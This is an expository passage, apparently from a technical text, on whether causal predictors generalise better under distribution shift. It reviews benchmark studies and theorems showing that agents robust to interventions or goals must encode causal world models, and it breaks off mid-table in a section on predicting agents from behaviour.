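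Some causal assumptions are unfalsifiable, as Jakobsen notes in *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), but outcomes observed while a model is in use can still refute a particular prediction, sometimes quickly. The two predictions for a dose of 3 were 3 and 1, a difference of 2. If individual responses have a standard deviation of 1, the average response of four patients has a standard error of 0.5, which is usually enough to tell which prediction is wrong. Raising the dose in small steps limits the harm from a wrong prediction, unless the response changes abruptly.

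Outcomes that take ten years to appear come too late to help anyone treated in the meantime, and some never appear. If a model wrongly predicts that high doses are harmful, a hospital that follows it will not give them, and so will never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

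## Do causal methods generalise better on real data?

The theorems so far apply only if certain mechanisms stay the same, and in most of the experiments the designers made sure that they did. Benchmarks built from real data can show how often the mechanisms stay the same when no one has arranged it. Researchers usually train predictors on some environments and compare their accuracy on a held-out target environment.

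By 2020, many papers had reported methods that beat ERM in such tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) pointed out that these papers used different datasets, network architectures and ways of choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. It also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since users have no labelled target data to guide the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven image datasets, nine methods and three rules for choosing settings. No method, including IRM, consistently beat carefully trained ERM.

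*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It also describes WILDS, a later collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals. Even methods that had done well on artificial tasks still lost a lot of accuracy on these datasets.

DomainBed compared training methods, but it could not test the advice to predict from causes, because nobody can pick out the causes among an image's pixels. Testing that advice requires data with named variables.

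### Sixteen tasks with named variables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks based on surveys, hospital records and similar tables. They drew on published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the inputs for each task into overlapping groups:

- **Causal** inputs almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
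- **Arguably causal** inputs include all the causal ones, plus any that plausibly affect the target or that affect it but may also respond to it.
- **Anti-causal** inputs are almost certainly effects of the target.

For diabetes, the causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change a person's weight and eating habits. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease were anti-causal.

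The next table describes four of the tasks. Nastl and Hardt plotted the accuracies without listing them, so the last column gives the approximate range of accuracies on their plots. Each range covers a constant guess and the predictors that use all inputs, only the arguably causal inputs, or only the causal inputs.

| Task | Environments differ in | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Accuracy in the target |
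|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Region of the US | 23 | 15 | 4 | 60–80% |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 95–96% |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 87–89% |

For each group of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained tree-based models, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out source data. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

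On all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all features had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target environment, up to statistical error. Those that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last.

The causal predictors also generally didn't lose less accuracy in the target than the all-features predictors, although a defender might expect a smaller drop to accompany their lower starting accuracy. On seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly more. It fell less only for death in hospital, where they gave almost every patient the same prediction. The all-features and arguably causal predictors had indistinguishable drops on 15 tasks.

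The count of 16 out of 16 gives large and small advantages equal weight. The choice of inputs matters a lot for predicting income, but for diabetes even a constant guess comes within about one percentage point of the best predictor. The causal predictors were also often very weak, and on seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common label. The five causal inputs for death in hospital were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which reveal little about how ill a patient is. A predictor that uses only these inputs poorly approximates the mechanism in the minimax theorem, but a hospital that wanted to predict from well-established causes would have the same five inputs.

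### Effects, causal training and causal discovery

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Models using only these inputs did no better than a constant guess in the source environment, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Yet adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the target on all five tasks.

These results are compatible because an input affects accuracy only if it changes yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 13% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure raises the probability to 30%. The best guess for everyone is still "no diabetes", so blood pressure alone doesn't improve accuracy. Combined with other risk factors, it may raise some people's probability above 50%. Nastl and Hardt also checked *balanced accuracy*, which gives both labels equal weight, and their main conclusions did not change.

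Eight of the tasks had enough source environments for IRM, V-REx and three other causally motivated training methods. None of the five beat ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs on any task. Most of their results fell between those of models with the causal inputs and models with the arguably causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found similar sets of stable inputs, or may have had little predictive power.

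Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks. On four, it rejected every set of inputs, so no set had the same relation to the target in all source environments. On the voting task, it found no causes. For unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week, which they regard as an effect of unemployment.

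The four rejections are direct evidence against exact invariance in this kind of data. But a test on a large sample can detect differences too small to matter for prediction, and the income task had 121,154 records. So approximate invariance may still hold on some of these tasks.

To check whether mislabelling a few inputs as causal or non-causal could explain their main result, Nastl and Hardt removed or added inputs one at a time. They also tried 500 random sets of inputs for each of 14 tasks. Some sets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether students at new schools would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Leaving out the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy. That skill is clearly a cause of success, so this exception does not favour causal predictors. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, and the new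 schools may test some that are rare in the training data.

Nastl and Hardt write that "our findings don't contradict the theory". They think its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They conclude that "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to provide real datasets where these methods succeed.

### Why non-causal inputs helped

The minimax theorem requires all direct causes to be recorded, and few surveys record nearly all of them. Non-causal inputs can partly make up for the missing causes. When Nastl and Hardt removed such inputs one at a time, accuracy on the income task fell significantly without marital status, relationship to the head of the household, or insurance through an employer. None of these has an obvious direct effect on income, but each is a clue to economic circumstances that the survey does not record. If those circumstances differ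 in the target region, these inputs will partly reflect the change, as the blood test did with the new strain.

Nastl and Hardt also offer a mathematical explanation: if every environment is a reweighting of the others, with positive weights, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift. If they depend on the label, as in label shift, the best classifier can change. The argument also favours using many inputs, since the weights can then depend on more of the outcome's causes, or clues to them.

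Nastl and Hardt simulated shifts of different sizes and found that the causal inputs predicted better than the full set of features only when the shift was strong and affected the anti-causal inputs alone. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the all-features predictor did better until the blood test had shifted by 1.41.

### Were the causal inputs stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, blame the choice of inputs. They examined plots of *concept shift*, a change between environments in how an input relates to the target, from Nastl and Hardt's appendix. They chose the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-features predictors: income, public health insurance and voting.

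Many of the inputs labelled causal had the largest concept shifts. These included race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulties with sight or thinking for public health insurance. Many of the non-causal inputs shifted little or not at all, so the all-features predictors had stable information that the causal predictors lacked. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden confounders.

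The plots give a separate value for each input, so a third possibility is that the relationship between the inputs changed. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2$ everywhere, and $X_2$ rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of $X_1$ in the source but is unrelated to $X_1$ in the target. The slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone is then 1.5 in the source and 1 in the target. Both inputs cause $Y$ through the same mechanism in both places, and a predictor that uses both still works. The plots therefore do not prove that Nastl and Hardt mislabelled anything.

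Whichever explanation is right, the reply helps explain the result but does not overturn it. Nastl and Hardt chose causes carefully from published research, and these still did not provide a stable basis for prediction. Machlanski and colleagues object that the study did not check stability before selecting inputs, but a user could make that check only between source environments.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causal inputs do win. The outcome is

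$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal input, $r$ contains the non-causal inputs, and $s$ is the strength of their association with $y$. (Read as a structural equation, this would make $r$ a cause too, so the formula has to be taken as a description of associations.) In the source, $s = 1$. The all-features predictor won when $s$ was still 1 in the target, and the causal predictor won when $s$ was −1.

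Suppose the noise and $b^\top r$ each have variance 1, $r$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$, and training data is unlimited. Then, for any value of $s$, the causal predictor has an error of $1 + s^2$ and the all-features predictor has an error of $1 + (1 - s)^2$.

| $s$ in the target | Causal predictor | All-features predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
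| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The causal predictor does better than the all-features predictor only if the association loses more than half its strength. On a benchmark where the association loses less, the all-features predictor will do better, even though the association is unstable.

### Accuracy on the line

The usual benchmarks may not contain shifts large enough to hurt ordinary predictors. One clue comes from plotting many models' accuracy in the target against their accuracy in the source. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. Where it holds, the model that is best in the source is usually among the best in the target too.

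*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites an explanation based on mild shifts. The line appears if examples are about as likely to occur in the target as in the source, and if a model is rarely right about an example that a more accurate model gets wrong. Teney and colleagues also found exceptions when they used a more varied selection of models. Some real datasets had no rising line, and on some of these, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy.

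Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with a rising line is *misspecified*, meaning that it cannot test whether avoiding unstable associations is useful. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if the non-causal associations reverse in the target or become weak enough relative to the noise.

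The simulation above shows why this condition rules out the line. Among models that differ only in the weight they give to $r$, from 0 for the causal predictor to 1 for the all-features predictor, a higher weight always reduces the error in the source. If $s = 1$ in the target, it reduces the error there too, and the points form a rising line. If $s$ is zero or negative, a higher weight always raises the target error, and the line slopes down. If $s$ is 0.5, the target error falls and then rises as the weight increases, so the points show no clear trend.

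Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their criterion to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), many of the image datasets had accuracy on the line and were therefore misspecified. They also analysed CivilComments, a collection of about two million comments on news sites, and found unstable associations in text.

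Their argument weakens DomainBed as evidence that causal methods cannot work. ERM may have won because using the background of a picture did not hurt its accuracy in the target domain. But if researchers apply this criterion and keep only the datasets where ordinary training does badly, causal methods will look better than they would at a typical new hospital. Such benchmarks can test whether a method copes with a harmful shift, but researchers need other data to estimate how common harmful shifts are.

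### Failures hidden in an average

A rising line can also hide harmful shifts that affect only part of the target data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a three-step method to search for such cases.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the source data, and record which target examples each one classifies correctly.
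2. Search for a set of target examples, of a chosen size, on which the models with higher source accuracy do worst relative to the others.
3. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

The next table gives the largest sets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target examples | Size of the set | Share of the target | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
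| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS (sketches as the target) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

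For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target and −0.60 over the selected 77%. These can both be true if the models that are more accurate in the source are also much more accurate on the remaining cases. Suppose one model is 10 points more accurate than another in the source. If it is 2 points less accurate on the selected 77% of the target and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%, it is about 3 points more accurate on the target overall.

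Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked several other explanations. Random sets of the same size still showed the strong positive correlation, and sets of the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the result. The correlation was weaker when they searched with one family of network architectures and measured it with another, but the conclusions were the same. In the X-ray data, the selected set had a larger share of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs than the target as a whole.

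However, a large set can involve little harm, because examples that every model classifies correctly can make the set much larger while hardly affecting the correlation. If all models are right about 950 examples and the better models do slightly worse on another 50, the correlation across all 1,000 is negative, but little accuracy is lost. In their final abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues make the moderate claim that overall figures can hide important failures, and the evidence supports it.

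The study does not show that causal methods would do better on these datasets, because it compared models that differed in architecture, pretraining and settings. The search also needs labelled target data, so nobody can run it before deployment. On the selected image datasets, correlations were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, for general-purpose image-text models that the researchers did not train on the source data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because the models' original training data may have included both environments or neither.

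### When there is a reason to expect failure

Harmful shifts do occur in practice, and people can sometimes predict them from how the data arose. Stanford HAI describes a dataset of chest X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube may do well on a similar test set. But because the tube is an effect of the diagnosis, we can predict that the model will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

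Nastl and Hardt describe a similar case, in which researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In records from 78 hospitals, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because doctors sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records could recommend sending them home, where they would not get that care. Using only causes as inputs would not solve the problem, because asthma did lower the risk in these hospitals by leading to intensive care. The model has to predict the effect of an intervention, which is keeping the patient at home.

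In another example, a hospital changed its information system in 2008, and models trained on raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. Models trained on records that grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity stayed fairly accurate. The grouping required medical knowledge of what each entry measured, but no causal training method.

Some causally motivated methods have also outperformed alternatives on real data. In the gene-expression experiment by Kostin and colleagues, a worst-case predictor beat ordinary regression once the test cells included new interventions. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results from 2024 on Terra Incognita. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) introduced a method called cDEEP. The version that used all inputs beat IRM, V-REx and Group DRO in most cases.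 It also beat the version restricted to causal inputs, although a theorem in the paper states that the restricted version is optimal in the worst case.

For ordinary shifts, such as a new region or another group of patients, the evidence favours using all the inputs and training the model well. The evidence is much weaker for rare and severe shifts. The minimax theorem concerns the worst environment in a large set, but each of Nastl and Hardt's tasks has only one target environment. Even if the 16 tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, we could be 95% confident only that all-features predictors do at least as well as causal ones in at least 83% of them. The tasks are also not independent, because four come from the same American survey.

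The right choice of predictor depends on how likely a severe shift is and how much harm it would do. In the simulation with $r$, suppose the association either keeps its strength in the target or reverses completely. The all-features predictor has the lower average error unless the association reverses in more than a quarter of target environments. If it reverses in 5% of them, the average errors are 1.2 for the all-features predictor and 2 for the causal one. But the all-features predictor has an error of 5 in those 5%, so a hospital that cannot tolerate an error above 3 should still choose the causal predictor.

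## Must an agent that adapts to change have learned a causal model?

In Nastl and Hardt's tests, the predictors that used every available input did best in new regions and new groups of patients, although they had not been given a causal model. Each test involved one fairly mild change. Richens and Everitt proved that a system that makes good decisions under a very large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Here, "learned" means that anyone who knew all the system's decisions could work out the model from them. The proof does not depend on how the system works or how it was trained.

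Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat. Suppose somebody connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. A device that kept the room comfortable after any such rewiring would have to take account of what each part does.

Richens and Everitt point out that the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, often cited for the same idea, shows only that at least one optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and that response could be the same in every state.

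### The theorem and its assumptions

The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on some variables in the environment. Prediction is a special case in which the decision is a guess and the utility is the negative of the loss.

A *local intervention* changes a variable in a way that depends only on the variable's own value, for example by fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with known probabilities. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts as a local intervention.

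Suppose the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture of local interventions. Its decisions then determine a causal model $P'$ that is close to the true model $P$:

$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta).$$

Here $v_i$ is a value of one variable and $pa_i$ are the values of its direct causes. The error limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta = 0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The result covers every variable that influences the utility, directly or through other variables, including those the agent never observes. If regret is zero, the decisions exactly determine the causal graph over these variables and its probabilities.

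The theorem has five main assumptions:

- The agent receives a description of each intervention as an input.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. Forecasting the weather meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the agent's utility function.
- No single policy is best in every environment. Otherwise the agent could do well everywhere without knowing anything about its surroundings.
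- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of $Y$ and the utility depends only on the average of $Y$, no decision will reveal that variable's effect. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the probability of drawing an exception at random is zero.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge the patients' risks without first experimenting on them. To do this well whichever treatment the patients have received, the doctor needs to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. A medical AI system that matches the doctor's performance needs to know this too.

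### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an agent guesses a binary variable $Y$ and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An observer wants to know $p$, the probability that $Y = 1$ when nobody intervenes. The observer can watch the agent's guesses under an intervention that sets $Y$ to 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it alone. Under this intervention,

$$P(Y = 1) = q + (1 - q)\,p.$$

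An optimal agent guesses 1 once this probability exceeds one half. If it switches from 0 to 1 at $q = 0.2$, then $0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5$, so $p = 0.375$.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. The regret from making the worse guess is the difference between $P(Y = 1)$ and $P(Y = 0)$, so if regret can be up to 0.1, the switch can occur anywhere from $P(Y = 1) = 0.45$ to $0.55$. The next table shows what the observer can conclude from a switch at $q = 0.2$.

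| Largest possible regret | Range for $p$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 to 0.56 |

The same method reveals causal arrows. Take the two coins that agree 90% of the time, and suppose the observer sets $X$ to 1 and the agent bets on $Y$. A bet on 0 would show that $Y$ causes $X$, because it would have a large regret if $X$ caused $Y$. A bet on 1 fits both directions, since either bet has zero regret if $Y$ causes $X$. To tell them apart, the observer can also set $Y$ to 0 with probability $q$ and vary $q$. If $X$ causes $Y$, an optimal agent keeps betting on 1 until $q$ reaches 0.44. If $Y$ causes $X$, it bets on 0 as soon as $q$ is above zero. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 switches to 0 when $q$ is between 0.39 and 0.5 if $X$ causes $Y$, and at 0.1 or below if $Y$ causes $X$. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can tell which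 way the arrow points even when the agent is imperfect.

The proof then works backwards from the variables that directly affect the utility. Suppose a hidden variable $Z$ causes $Y$, and the observer has already found that $Y = 1$ with probability 0.9 if $Z = 1$ and 0.2 if $Z = 0$. Then $p = 0.2 + 0.7\,P(Z = 1)$, so an observer who infers $p = 0.375$ from the agent's guesses about $Y$ can calculate that $P(Z = 1) = 0.25$, even though the agent never sees $Z$.

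Errors in $p$ lead to larger errors in $P(Z = 1)$. With regret of up to 0.1, the same switch implies only that $P(Z = 1)$ is between 0.16 and 0.34, because the error in $p$ is divided by 0.7. If $Z$ changed the probability of $Y$ by only 0.1, the error in $P(Z = 1)$ would be ten times the error in $p$. An arrow too weak to distinguish from such errors will be missing from the reconstructed graph, but the procedure never adds an arrow that does not exist.

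Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables. They simulated agents that chose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret limit. Even when the limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the method found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers calculated the agents' decisions from the true environments, so the test provides no evidence about what trained systems learn.

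### The converse, and a limit on training

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough for low regret. Anyone with the true model can calculate the best decision under any intervention. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error. Suppose an agent acts on $p = 0.35$ when the true value is 0.375. It will switch at $q = 0.23$ instead of 0.2, and its regret will never exceed about 0.04. Doubling the error in $p$ raises that limit to about 0.07.

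The same causal model can be used for any other utility that depends on its variables. An agent that adapts well while pursuing one goal therefore has, in principle, enough information to pursue many others.

The theorem also implies that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions. If one could, an observer could recover the model from the trained agent, so the data would have determined it after all. By the causal hierarchy theorem, records of the two coins are not enough to find the arrow between them, so training on those records cannot guarantee an agent that bets well under every intervention.

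Even unlabelled data from the target environments can help an agent adapt. If an intervention on $Y$ changes the distribution of $X$, then $Y$ must influence $X$. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new environments often involves a hidden causal discovery problem.

### Agents that change their environment

The thermostat does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because its decisions change the temperature. Most robots don't meet them either. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that it does. Their algorithm reconstructs the causal model from an agent's optimal policies and can use causal knowledge the observer already has.

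They also studied environments with several agents. Under certain conditions, the policies of one robust agent reveal the full causal model, and an observer can then use it to find the best policies for the others. For example, an observer might learn from one factory robot how a different robot in the same factory should behave.

### Agents with many goals

An agent may also have to pursue new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem for this case in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as *transition probabilities*, the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after each action. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

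The goals in the proof require the agent to choose between two incompatible aims. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up an item with probability 0.7, and the robot will make ten attempts. It can aim for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$. When $r = 6$, the robot is more likely to get more than six successes (65%). When $r = 7$, it is more likely to get at most seven (62%). An optimal robot therefore changes its aim when $r$ reaches 7. An observer who sees this can conclude that the gripper's success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range.

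In general, let $n$ be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can pursue, and suppose that its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. If the true transition probability is $P$, the error in the reconstructed one is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.1 for an optimal agent with goals of up to 51 steps. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate if its goals have up to 501 steps. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot about its environment if it performs that well on very long tasks.

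Rare events are an exception. If $P = 0.001$ and the goals have up to 51 steps, the error can be more than six times as large as $P$, even for an optimal agent, so such an agent may know very little about a rare accident.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need to have learned any transition probabilities. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and that action can be the same whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability.

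They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful limit on the error. The reconstructed model was still accurate on average, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. This suggests that good average performance can be enough to recover an accurate model, at least in a small environment.

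An agent needs less causal knowledge to adapt to new goals than to new environments. Suppose the state at each step includes two coins that usually land the same way. To plan for any goal, the agent needs to know how its actions change the probability of each pair of results. It doesn't need to know which coin copies the other until someone intervenes on one of them.

### Agents that must work out where they are

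In all these results, the observer varies an input that specifies the agent's goal or environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that know their goal but have to infer the environment from what has happened so far.

Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings. Both have a junction that looks the same, but the robot must turn left in one building and right in the other. If it performs well in both, its memory at the junction must usually differ between them. Yamin and colleagues proved a numerical version of this. Suppose the robot always reaches the junction, a wrong turn there reduces its reward by at least 1, later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones, and its overall performance in each building is within 0.1 of the best possible. Then an observer who could read the robot's memory at the junction could identify the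 building at least 90% of the time.

That does not require much of a model, since a single bit is enough to record the building. The robot also doesn't need to remember differences that never affect its choice of action. A second theorem gives conditions under which an observer can recover local transition probabilities from the memory. The memory must contain enough information to predict the value of each action for a rich set of test goals. But this premise is already close to the conclusion, because these values are averages over the possible next states. If a test goal is to reach a certain state next, its value is the probability of reaching that state.

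A causal model can help an agent that does not know what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) considers sequential decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state (POMDPs). The agent assigns joint probabilities to the possible states and environments. For plans of limited length, the best achievable value keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on, so those methods can still find good policies.

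### Are the premises too strong?

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that the original theorem gives the agent each intervention as an input, whereas a real agent has to detect changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that copes without this input could also cope with it by ignoring it. Any knowledge needed when the input is given is therefore also needed when it is not.

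The reply is correct, but it makes the premise harder to satisfy. In the guessing example with $p = 0.375$, an agent that knows nothing about $q$ cannot guarantee a regret below 0.2. Its best strategy is to guess 1 in 80% of cases, which gives a regret of 0.2 both when nobody intervenes and when somebody always sets $Y$ to 1. No such agent could meet a regret limit of 0.1, so the theorem would not apply to any of them.

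It also matters whether the agent can practise in each new environment. The formal theorem doesn't limit the data the agent uses to find its policies. A simple learner could try both guesses many times in each environment and keep the better one. An observer could then reconstruct the causal model from the learner's final choices, even though the learner knew nothing about each environment before practising in it. For this reason, Richens and Everitt limit their conclusion about what agents must know to agents that adapt without retraining.

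The number of interventions is another concern. Ten binary variables, each of which can be left alone, flipped, or set to 0 or 1, allow more than a million combinations, not counting mixtures. No real system has been tested on so many. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the model, though they do not prove it. The guessing example supports this expectation. An observer who knows only that the agent is optimal at $q = 0.1$, where it guesses 0, and at $q = 0.3$, where it guesses 1, can infer that $p$ is between 0.29 and 0.44.

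The assumption that the observer knows the utility function may be the hardest to meet in practice. Suppose the agent switches at $q = 0.2$, but values a correct guess of 1 twice as much as a correct guess of 0. It should then switch when $P(Y = 1)$ reaches one third, so $p$ is 0.17 rather than 0.375. The same behaviour fits both combinations of utility and model. Levine notes that without further assumptions, no one can recover both the utility and the model from behaviour alone. Using the training reward as the utility may not solve the problem, because a trained system often pursues something else in new conditions.

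### What does this imply about a particular trained system?

The theorem alone cannot give a hospital a guarantee about a particular system, because it assumes low regret in the new environments, which is what the hospital wants to establish. The converse shows that someone could use an accurate causal model to calculate good decisions, but not that a system containing the model will make them.

The theorem also leaves open what the model looks like inside the agent, or whether the agent represents it at all, as Levine points out. An agent could be just a long table that lists the best guess for each value of $q$ in steps of 0.001. An observer can work out that $p$ is about 0.375 from the row where the guesses change from 0 to 1, but that number is not written anywhere in the table. A table for a complicated environment would be impossibly large, so a real system would need a more compact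 method, which still might not resemble a causal graph.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour does not require an explicit internal one. Richens and colleagues argue that general agents cannot avoid learning a world model. With the later theorem, they showed that such an agent's policy must contain the information in a world model, but they acknowledge that this does not prove the agent uses the model to plan. An agent without an explicit model, of the kind Brooks had in mind, is therefore still possible.

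Finding out what a system represents requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt cite experiments on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is much more direct evidence that a system uses a model than behaviour alone, but it comes from one network and one simple game. Looking inside can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour, for example when an agent has a good model but plans badly.

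Richens and colleagues hope that developers will eventually extract world models from capable agents and use those models to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Their method needs access only to the agent's policy, so it could work on a system whose internals are secret. Nobody knows how much work this would take at scale. Levine lists an open problem for the original theorem, which is how many experiments an observer would need if each one showed only a single action, and suggests starting with environments that have two variables.

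## Can an agent's choices in a new environment be predicted from its past behaviour?

An observer who had seen an agent adapt well to a huge range of interventions could work out its causal model and use that to predict its next choice. Most observers have much less evidence. A hospital considering an AI system for choosing treatments, for example, may have records of the system's decisions from only one environment, and no evidence that it adapts well to others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what such records imply about an agent's choices in other environments.

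### The agent's internal model

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it used an SCM to find the decision with the highest expected utility. They call this SCM the agent's internal model. It has to match the agent's choices but need not resemble anything inside the agent. In this sense, an agent "believes" whatever its internal model implies.

The internal model may be wrong. Let $P_d$ be the actual distribution of the variables in the training environment when the agent takes decision $d$, and let $\hat P_d$ be the distribution under the internal model. The agent is *grounded* in that environment if $\hat P_d = P_d$ for every decision. A grounded agent correctly predicts the results of its own decisions in the training environment, but it can still be wrong about any other intervention. Bellot and colleagues consider grounding a reasonable assumption for an agent that learned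 by trial and error in that environment.

The observer can estimate $P_d$ from the records if the agent sometimes tried every decision in every situation. Now suppose that the target environment differs by a shift $\sigma$, which the agent knows about. Let $Y$ be the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c$ the agent's inputs. The *preference gap*

$$\Delta_{d_1 > d_0} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d_1), c] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d_0), c]$$

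measures how much better the agent expects $d_1$ to be than $d_0$ in the target. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision is not the best in any internal model that fits the records. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

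### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem using a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Let $Y = 1$ if the patient does well, and let $Z$ be the patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1.

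The next table compares two internal models. Each pair of numbers gives $Y$ under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | $Z$ in training | $Y$ in training | $Y$ if $Z$ is set to 1, model A | $Y$ if $Z$ is set to 1, model B |
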